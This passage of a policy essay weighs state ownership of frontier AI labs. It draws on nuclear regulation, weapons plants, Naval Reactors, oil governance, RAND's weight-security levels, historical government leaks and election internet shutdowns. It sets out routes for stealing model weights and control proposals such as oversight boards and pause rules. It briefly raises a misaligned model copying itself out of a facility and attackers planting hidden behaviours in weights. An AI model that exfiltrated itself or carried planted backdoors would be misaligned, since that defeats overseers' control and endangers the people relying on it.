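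President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, while development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight credible, though it owes its own existence to the split. Nixon had proposed the reorganization during an energy crisis, partly to speed up licensing. The split did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although the AEC had approved that plant's construction. Still, Walker and Wellock judge that it became harder for people with development goals to override safety decisions.

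The NRC also regulates the reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which is federally owned, so public ownership is compatible with an outside regulator. Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators fined public polluters less often than private ones, which is a reason to expect some leniency. But a lenient outside regulator is very probably better than none.

Separation took twenty years. Congressional staff considered it after the 1956 dispute but advised against it, mainly because there were too few qualified people to staff a second agency. A government that nationalized the leading AI companies would face the same shortage, because it would have just hired many of the people who could check its work.

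### The weapons plants

The AEC mostly regulated reactors that other people owned. In the nuclear weapons complex, the government owned the plants, hired contractors to run them, and oversaw their safety itself. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, reported that the complex had operated for nearly half a century without independent external oversight. High Country News' *Workers need protection* reported that the Department of Energy was also the only federal agency exempt from regulation by the national workplace safety agency.

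Hanford, in Washington State, made about two-thirds of the plutonium for the American arsenal and left 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, many of which have leaked. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in a secret military experiment. People living downwind learned of it only in 1986, when the Department of Energy released old documents. The weapons program had reason to be secretive because it was a target for spies, but the secrecy also kept neighbors and most of Congress from learning about the risks.

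Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs. Serious fires broke out there in 1957 and 1969, and plutonium contaminated land outside the plant. In 1986 an internal Department of Energy memo described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal. In June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Plutonium work stopped that November, and in 1992 the contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $18.5 million.

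The raid is good evidence that one part of a state can check another. The FBI did not answer to the energy secretary and could enter with a warrant, whereas a department's own inspectors would hardly raid their employer. But the raid came after more than three decades of production. *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, said that cleaning up all the department's sites could cost as much as $1 trillion, and that the department had spent more than $23 billion between 1989 and 1993 without finishing the cleanup of a single major facility.

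Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board nine months before the raid, after Chernobyl and growing concern about the aging plants. The law was a compromise that, according to a Board history, made the Board an expert adviser to the energy secretary instead of a regulator. The secretary must give its five members access to the plants and respond to their recommendations, but need not accept them. Nine years later the Board argued that it had improved safety without "unnecessary regulatory layers", and that further outside regulation was not in the national interest. It may have been right, though a new regulator could also have taken over much of its work.

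The Board's influence depends on seeing what happens inside the plants. In 2018 the department issued an order narrowing the Board's access to facilities, staff and information, and Congress had to strengthen the law to protect that access. A purely advisory body could have done little if Congress had sided with the department.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a program of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is evidence that self-regulation does not always fail. It designs, runs and regulates the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and it reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Congress left it outside the Safety Board's authority. When the congressional auditors inspected its laboratories in 1991, they found no significant deficiencies, in sharp contrast to their findings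 elsewhere in the department.

The Navy's record is impressive but less conclusive than it sounds. Civilian power reactors have had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, we would expect about one accident over 7,000 reactor-years, with a 35% chance of none. The record also depends on what counts as an accident. The nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a leak led to a reactor shutdown that left the submarine without enough power to surface. The Navy does not count this as a reactor accident, because the reactor did not fail dangerously.

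Even so, the contrast with Hanford is striking, since both programs belonged to the same government and operated in secret during the same decades. People who have studied Naval Reactors usually credit its management. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from the late 1940s until 1982, and directors since then have served terms of about eight years, far longer than most military postings. A director who approves a shortcut is therefore likely to still be in charge if it goes wrong. The director also has technical authority over design, training and operation, so a fleet commander in a hurry can't simply overrule a safety decision. Rickover interviewed officers himself and sailed on the first sea trials of almost every nuclear ship, which made it hard to blame anyone else for a fault. Crews also had to report small faults to headquarters, which used the reports to warn other ships.

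A law could give the director of an AI laboratory a long term and the final say on safety. Personal responsibility and honest reporting are harder to legislate, because they depend on whom the government appoints and on how managers treat the first engineer who brings bad news. A long term would also protect a bad director. Even Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's nuclear propulsion program for decades, accepted gifts from a submarine builder, and the Navy formally censured him for it in 1985.

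The Navy also has its own reasons to be cautious, because its crews live beside the reactors and an accident could close foreign ports to its ships. By contrast, a stolen or misbehaving AI model would mostly harm people outside the laboratory. The Navy also builds many reactors to a few well-understood designs, whereas a frontier laboratory aims to train models more capable than any it has tested before. Naval Reactors shows that a state can regulate itself well, but under conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

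### Separation in the oil industry

Norway is the best-known example of a state that separated these roles from the start of an industry. The state-owned company Statoil produced oil, a ministry set policy, and a separate agency regulated every producer, including Statoil. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* describes how this reduced conflicts of interest and let Statoil concentrate on business.

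*Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) examines ten countries to see whether others should copy Norway in giving oil policy, regulation and commercial operations to separate state bodies. Separation worked where the state had capable institutions and strong political competition. Countries with weak institutions sometimes did better by keeping the three roles together until they had trained more people. Nigeria was among the most difficult cases because its politics were too competitive for one body to control the industry, but its institutions were too weak for separation to work. *Oil and Governance* (2011) notes that Angola built a productive oil industry with almost no separation.

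Countries with weak institutions struggle to separate the state oil company from its regulator, partly because they have few skilled people to divide between them. *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* (Heller and Marcel, 2012) points out that separation requires a country to fund, staff and train three bodies at once. If the best engineers all work for the oil company, the regulator has to believe whatever the company says. Heller and Marcel suggest that some countries may combine the roles at first and separate them later, but this works only if other institutions have become strong enough by then to check the company.

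These studies measured output, revenue and accountability, not accidents, so they are indirect evidence about safety. Angola's success at producing oil, for example, is weak evidence of how safely it did so. The United States also has far stronger institutions than most of these countries, but in AI its government is closer to a new oil producer than to Norway, because much of the expertise is in a few companies. The government could let a state laboratory check itself while training a regulator, but that transition took two decades in the American nuclear industry, and frontier models change every few months.

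### Seven safety features for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed plan for avoiding these failures in AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should run such a project, but proposes seven safety features in case it does.

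| Feature | Past failure it addresses | How a government could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Required risk reports, dissent channels and whistleblower protection | The AEC withheld its cooling tests from Congress | Restrict who sees the reports, or punish staff who speak up |
| Pause rules | The AEC approved construction before settling safety questions | Accept weak or conditional evidence of safety |
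| A binding expert board | The AEC and the energy secretary could overrule their advisers | Leave seats empty or remove members |
| Separate audit and risk monitoring | The weapons plants policed themselves | Dismiss the auditors or cut their budget |
| A separate body to assess foreign rivals | Fear of Soviet progress hurried the AEC | Press analysts to exaggerate the threat |
| Research on verifying international agreements | None of these cases | Neglect to fund it |
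| Limits on using AI to speed up AI research | None, since the problem is new | Raise the limits when a rival seems close |

The board is the most important of the seven. An act of Congress would give it authority to approve or forbid the training of much larger models and the use of new models inside the project. This authority would correct the main weakness of the Safety Board and of the AEC's expert committee. Members would need expertise in AI's catastrophic risks, and risky, irreversible decisions would require more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests basing appointments on those of the Safety Board, where at most three of the five members may belong to one party. If the AI board had the same limit and needed four votes out of five to let a model proceed, one party's members could not approve it alone.

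The pause rules would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt. At set points, the project could continue only if its staff presented a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe. This would put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, which the AEC failed to do in 1956.

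Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The rules would therefore be most restrictive when leaders most wanted to ignore them. A president who believed that China was six months behind would face great pressure to accept a promise that the safety questions would be answered later. A separate body for assessing rivals would help, because the people building the model could no longer exaggerate the threat to justify moving quickly. But if it sat in the Department of Defense, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests it might, its analysts could have their own reasons to emphasize foreign threats.

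The dissent channels draw on the NRC, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. A representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". That is hard to prove for an AI model that has not yet harmed anyone, so Hastings-Woodhouse favors protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. These protections matter more in a secret project than in a company, because staff on a secret project could go to prison for taking their concerns to a newspaper.

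Limits on automated research would keep it from overwhelming human reviewers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI made research 30 times faster, checking it could take at least 30 times as many human hours. The board would approve the limits, so how firm they were would depend on how firm the board was.

Effective oversight therefore depends almost entirely on whether a president could remove the overseers, and recent experience is discouraging. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. In June 2025 Trump also removed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said he was dismissed without cause. The NRC's statutory independence had lasted fifty years largely because presidents chose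 to respect it.

Congress could make an AI board harder to evade by making the project's funding for each new stage of training depend on the board's approval. A president could still replace the members with loyalists, but the Senate would have to confirm them, and if the seats were left empty, the project would lose funding rather than escape oversight.

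## Would weights be harder to steal in state custody?

No company can match a government's vetting agencies, counterintelligence services and guarded sites, so protection against theft is the most intuitive benefit of state custody. It is also the fourth premise of the case for public ownership. But a state can provide a company with most of this protection without taking the weights, and American agencies have lost some extremely valuable secrets.

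### How a thief could take the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other targets. An outside intruder usually starts far from the weights. The hackers who broke into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. From there, an intruder collects passwords, moves to more important machines, and eventually copies the weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews with 21 experts, explains that the weights could leave through the data center's main network, the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines, or a hidden channel.

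The size of the weights helps defenders because large files take longer to copy. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but 144 days if the hardware around the weights lets out only one megabit per second, which gives defenders far longer to notice. But that limit also allows only about 30,000 tokens of text a second, which is enough for 300 AI agents writing 100 tokens a second each but far too little for a company with hundreds of millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits can work without severe harm to legitimate use.

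People with authorized access can take model weights without breaking in. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after Meta shared it with outside researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model in early 2024. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

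The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose that 1,000 employees can copy the weights, and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of doing so for a foreign government. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 9.5%. Vetting that halves each person's risk lowers this to 4.9%, but cutting the number of people to 30 lowers it to 0.3%. A company can make such a cut without any help from the state. Some of RAND's experts wanted access limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

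Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and that the route stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. A supplier that makes chips or writes software for the data center could do much more damage.

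Physical access can defeat even a computer with no network connection. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The Stuxnet attack, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian state uranium plant, even though the plant had no internet connection and the state very much wanted to protect it. Somebody had probably plugged in an infected drive. The attack reportedly cost around a billion dollars, as Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Brundage still thinks weights are worth trying to protect, despite attackers' many advantages.

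### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND sorted defenses into five security levels according to the attackers they could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defenses it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
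| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and getting through one doesn't help with the next, then 25% of attacks get through two layers, about 6% get through four, and 0.4% get through eight. Attacks succeed more often than this if an insider holds the keys to several layers or if several layers share a flaw.

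RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that fully achieving it would likely require help from the national security community. SL5 calls for protection equal to what the government gives its most sensitive secrets, and for hardware and software from extremely reliable sources. A company would also have to find unknown flaws in its own systems before a foreign intelligence service did. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

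### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Work on SL5 has moved from a list of goals to draft designs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, published in March for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would train and run their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit within a single building, in an even more isolated enclave that would run only code the company had tested and signed. Staff would have to carry large files between enclaves on encrypted drives.

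The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, so any leading developer is very unlikely to be at SL5 now. Some gaps are in equipment the developers don't make. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that chipmakers' commercial security designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. A state laboratory would have to buy the same chips. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out an SL5 design for buildings that run trained models, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

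Anthropic has been fairly open about its shortcomings. It said in its stock-market prospectus that it had recently delayed training to strengthen protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Dario Amodei then wrote that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security "than we had at that time", as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. This is good evidence that a private company will sometimes delay training to improve security, and that one of the leading developers did not think its security was good enough.

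Anthropic's policy also shows how competition holds security back. The company used to promise to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments, including one tied to RAND's levels, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework likewise recommended something close to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline computers and added fingerprint checks.

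The best-known thefts from these companies have involved documents and messages, not the weights of their best models. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, and the story came out more than a year later. A company that handled the theft of a model the same way could leave the government unaware of it for just as long.

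### What the state can add, and whether it must own the weights

| What the state can add | What it does | How a private company can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Investigators check a person's finances, foreign contacts and past | A classified contract, or a new law |
| Counterintelligence | Agents look for foreign spies and track the agencies that send them | Cooperation with the FBI |
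| Classified facilities | Shielded, guarded buildings with separate networks | Government approval of the company's own building, or space on a federal site |
| Threat intelligence | Secret warnings about who is attacking and how | Cleared staff who may receive the warnings |

None of these requires the government to own the weights or even to hold them. Lockheed Martin, which is owned by private shareholders, designs secret aircraft using cleared employees in government-approved buildings. The government could extend the same system to AI companies. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers that private companies would build. The government holds a copy of an OpenAI model at Los Alamos, but it could have secured a company's building instead.

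Clearances are probably the hardest of the four for a company to imitate. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting. They call this the strongest feasible private approximation but leave open whether it is good enough. American law forbids most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but exempts the government and some of its contractors. The ban is a smaller handicap than it sounds, since Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two such tests while spying. The government's access to criminal and intelligence records is much more useful.

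*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only the government has the powers needed for SL5, such as running secure sites and providing counterintelligence, and that market forces do not pay for security at this level. It proposes a partnership in which the government shares costs, guarantees purchases or provides shared facilities. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* similarly proposes a national effort to reach that level. The government is already providing some help. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes draft recommendations on AI data centers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards agency.

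Ownership could still improve security, because SL5 makes an exception for models in commercial use. A company has to keep those weights on machines that customers can reach, at least indirectly, or lose revenue. A state that had no need to sell its best model could isolate every copy. But a government could also forbid a company to offer a particularly dangerous model online, and make strict security a condition of operating. State ownership improves security here only if the state is more willing to give up the revenue itself than to make a company give it up.

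A takeover would also create risks while it was under way. Staff would have to move to new facilities with the weights and software, and Thiergart and colleagues stress that nobody can add SL5 construction and hardware at short notice. Clearances take months and normally require citizenship, which many AI researchers lack. For a year or more, the government might own the weights while the company's old security still protected them, and some employees might be angry and looking for other jobs.

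### Secrets that governments have lost

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a secure state AI project, and Soviet spies penetrated it thoroughly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. The British had cleared him despite signs of a communist past, and the Americans relied on that clearance. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Investigators identified him only in 1949, after American codebreakers read old Soviet messages, and by then the Soviet Union was about to test a bomb of very similar design.

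A guarded building would probably protect the weights much better than the methods used to train them. Nobody could memorize a file of weights as Fuchs memorized parts of a bomb's design. What he stole is more like a laboratory's know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

Security problems at the weapons laboratories continued after Fuchs. In 1999, after a scandal over suspected Chinese spying, a presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman examined the laboratories' security. It called the Department of Energy a dysfunctional bureaucracy incapable of reforming itself, and found that two decades of warnings had had little effect. At one site, staff had taken almost four years to repair a broken doorknob that left sensitive areas accessible. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security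 Administration, a semi-independent agency, to run the weapons complex. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the agency's plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium.

The government's vetting system has also become a source of risk. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which kept records on federal employees, revealed that hackers had copied background-check files on 21.5 million people. American officials linked the hackers to China. The files listed debts, drug use, relatives and foreign friends, and included 5.6 million people's fingerprints. Such details would help a foreign intelligence service bribe or blackmail a cleared engineer. If the government cleared the staff of the leading AI laboratories, it would have to guard a similar file on each of them.

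A CIA leak is closer to the theft of weights, because the thief took software from a network without an internet connection. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. CIA investigators found that the programmers had shared administrator passwords, and that their unit had no effective controls on removable drives and had cared more about building tools than protecting them. The thief took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, which is about 22 times the size of Kimi K3. So size and isolation alone don't make a file on a government network safe. The investigators also warned that if the thief had given the material to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

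The closest precedent comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend American networks. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established how it got them. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers and demand ransom, reaching 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. NotPetya, which used EternalBlue among other tools, spread the next month and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

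A stolen model could follow the same path from a state's secret collection to criminals and hostile governments. This would be worse in one respect, because no update could make the stolen model harmless. With EternalBlue, Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw two months before WannaCry, and anyone who had installed it was protected.

Private companies have done badly too. In 2024 American officials revealed that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into major telephone companies, at least nine by a later count. The hackers collected call records on a huge number of people and listened to some calls by political figures. They also reached the systems for court-ordered wiretaps that a 1994 law requires companies to have. Having companies give the government copies of their weights could create a similar risk, since thieves can also exploit access that a state demands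 for itself. In August 2025 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, joined the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners in warning of a sustained Chinese campaign to gain long-term access to critical networks worldwide. Salt Typhoon also breached government systems, spending months inside one state's National Guard network in 2024. In August 2026 the NSA joined a warning that another China-linked group was attacking military targets as well as critical infrastructure (NSA, 2026).

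These failures are a poor guide to which kind of custody is safer, because people learn about a theft only when the victim notices and somebody talks. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Apparent successes can also mislead. Thousands of people at Bletchley Park kept Britain's wartime codebreaking secret from the public until the 1970s, but one of them, John Cairncross, was passing decoded messages to the Soviet Union.

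States also hold the most attractive targets. Suppose an intelligence agency faces 100 serious attacks in a year and stops 98, while a company faces five and stops four. The agency suffers two thefts and the company one, even though each attack on the agency is a tenth as likely to succeed. A leading AI company in 2026 is probably a top target, so its past record against ordinary hackers is a poor guide to how it will fare in the future.

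The record is weak support for state custody itself. The CIA and NSA had clearances, guarded buildings and plenty of money, and they still lost their hacking tools. But AI companies that grew up as fast-moving software firms would very likely be more secure with expert help from these agencies, and it would be foolish to refuse that help because the agencies have failed before.

### One large target or several smaller ones

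Public ownership might improve security by merging the leading developers, leaving fewer places to steal weights from. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this argument. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and closer access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so a rival state might attack it harder and sooner, perhaps before the new defenses were ready. Some of the risk also grows with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several companies combined.

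Suppose three companies each face an independent 10% chance of theft per year. The chance that at least one loses its weights is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%. A merged project would be an improvement if its risk were 15%, but not if the stronger attacks on it raised the risk to 30%. Whether merging helps also depends on which thefts matter.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets at least one model | Chance that a thief gets the best model |
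|---|---|---|
| Three companies, 10% each | 27% | 10% |
| One project, 15% | 15% | 15% |
| One project, 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three companies, 4% each after government help | 12% | 4% |
| Three companies, 10% each, plus a government site at 5% with copies of all three models | 31% | 15% |

If the three companies' models are almost equally dangerous, the first column of figures matters more, and a merged project with a 15% risk of theft does well. If only the best model is dangerous, the merged project does worse than the separate companies, because any theft from it would include the best model. The first column is probably closer to the truth today, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the three risks are not really independent, since the companies use many of the same chips, cloud providers and software. If one flaw exposed all three at once,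 the chance of at least one theft would be nearer to 10% than 27%, and the case for merging would be weaker.

Forethought points out that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them. With these numbers, that works better than even a fairly successful merger. Forethought is unsure whether a single project would lower the chance of theft overall. It expects centralization to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying.

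The last row of the table gives a rough estimate of the risk added by the extra copies that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the government demand. Even though the government site is twice as secure as each company, adding it raises the chance of at least one theft from 27% to 31%, and the chance of losing the best model from 10% to 15%.

### What guarding the weights still protects

Protecting weights matters less if a thief can soon download a similar model for free. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in its October report *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). So a thief who stole the weights of a model already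 on sale would gain a lead of about three to seven months over people who waited for a similar open-weight model.

A few months can matter a good deal. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its developer can offer it to defenders first, so they can repair the worst flaws before criminals have anything comparable. Secrecy also protects unreleased models. If a thief took a model four months before its release, its lead over open-weight models would be about seven months instead of three. Thiergart and colleagues have this situation in mind when they name a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5. A model from such a laboratory could help a thief build better models, so its value might grow after the theft instead of fading.

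Strong security has two other benefits that don't depend on the lag. It makes it harder for an attacker to alter the weights, such as by planting a hidden behavior in a model that hospitals or the army rely on. It also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself outside the facility. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the defenses against such copying overlap substantially with those against foreign spies, although their draft contains nothing aimed specifically at misaligned models.

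But a rival can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models without permission. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, partly through resellers that hid who was asking.

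Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in April that distilled copies do not reproduce a model's full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). But if the agencies are right, distillation is partly why open-weight models are only months behind, and making it harder would also make the weights more worth guarding.

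State custody by itself would do very little to prevent distillation. A model is useful only if people can see its answers, so however securely the state stored the weights, customers could still collect those answers and train their own models on them. A state could stop this by letting only cleared officials use its best models, but then everyone else would lose access to them.

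## Would the state misuse models it owns?

The fifth premise of the case for public ownership is that a state would not turn its models against its critics or use them to stay in power. Strong security does not ensure this, because it protects the weights from thieves but does not restrain the officials who lawfully hold them. Supporters and opponents of public ownership both fear that whoever controls the best models will have too much power over everyone else, but they disagree about whether company owners or officials are the greater danger.

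### Answering to voters, or to whoever holds office

Sanders argues that a handful of billionaires are shaping the future of AI "with virtually no democratic input", and that the public needs enough votes to stop them. This argument has considerable merit.

Public ownership would bring a model under rules that democracies developed to control powerful institutions. Voters can't dismiss the head of an AI company, and sometimes the other shareholders can't either. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes in Meta. The US Constitution forbids government agencies to punish speech or search people's papers without good reason, but it mostly doesn't bind private companies. Journalists can use freedom of information law to demand documents from an agency but not from a company.

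The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that ownership gives officials more ways to apply pressure, and that decisions about what a model may tell people would become political. It cites Greg Lukianoff, the head of a free speech organization, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". A government that uses its models to influence what voters read can also influence the elections that are supposed to hold it to account. This makes AI different from most things a state might own. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, which some voters would consider accountability. An administration with the same kind of stake in an AI company could decide how a chatbot describes the president.

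But the institute's best example of political pressure involves companies that the government doesn't own. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. If this example is a reason to doubt public ownership, it is also a reason to doubt that private ownership would protect models from political pressure.

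Some people who share Bernie Sanders's goals have a different objection. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, agree that the concentration of power among technology owners is the most urgent risk from AI. But they share the worry that a financial stake would make the government favor the companies, for example by removing regulations and suppressing competition. They would instead tax the companies and build a public model to compete with the private ones. Their main example is Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. But Norway gets most of its oil money from taxes and from its direct stakes in oil fields, which weakens the example. A government that taxed AI heavily could come to depend on it in the same way. Their public model has a clearer advantage, since people who distrusted it could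 use another one.

### Internet shutdowns and wiretaps

Telecoms are a useful test because a government that wants to silence or watch people usually needs a carrier's help, and both states and private investors own carriers. In *Blocking the Bottleneck*, Freyburg and Garbe (2018) examined 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016. For each, they recorded whether the state held a majority of at least one internet provider, whether the country was an autocracy, whether people outside the government committed election violence, and whether the government disrupted the internet around the vote. Blocking WhatsApp or deliberately slowing connections counted as a disruption.

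They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that always accompany an outcome, instead of estimating an average effect. Two combinations covered all ten shutdowns. Six happened in autocracies with a state-majority provider, whether or not there was violence. The other four happened where there was no such provider but the election was violent. Their case-by-case data give these shutdown counts:

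| | State holds a majority of at least one provider | No state-majority provider |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 6 of 6 elections | 3 of 5 elections |
| Democracies | 0 of 14 elections | 1 of 8 elections |
| All | 6 of 20 elections | 4 of 13 elections |

Shutdowns occurred in about 30% of elections both with and without a state-majority provider. The kind of government mattered far more. Within the autocracies, ownership seems to matter, but the difference comes from only two elections, the ones without a shutdown. If ownership had no effect, there would still be an 18% chance of both falling in the right-hand column. The only shutdown in a country classed as a democracy was in Gabon, which two widely used indexes rated as an autocracy.

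The study has other limits. It put a country in the left-hand column if the country had even one small state provider, because state carriers often run the cables that other providers depend on. Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea interfere with the internet so often that it is hard to tie any one disruption to an election. The study counted Uganda as having no state-majority provider, but a company run by the Libyan government owned 69% of one of Uganda's largest carriers, and the Ugandan government owned the rest.

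When Uganda's government ordered carriers to block social media in February 2016, the major ones complied, including MTN and Airtel, which belong to South African and Indian companies. Vodafone Uganda, whose owners were mainly British and Dutch, stayed online. In the Republic of Congo, three private companies made up the whole market, and the government was still able to impose a blackout. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that a carrier is more likely to resist if its owners come from an established democracy, where they might face public condemnation or legal trouble for helping.

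A democracy's restraint may also not last. Tanzania was one of the 14 democratic cases with a state-majority provider and no shutdown in 2015. Mail & Guardian's *Internet shutdowns in Africa threaten democracy* (2021) lists it among the countries that cut off internet access during elections in 2020. Guinea is on the same list, but had no state-majority provider in the earlier study. This record supports the conclusion of allAfrica's *Offline and Silenced* that neither governments nor corporations can be relied on to protect Africans' digital rights.

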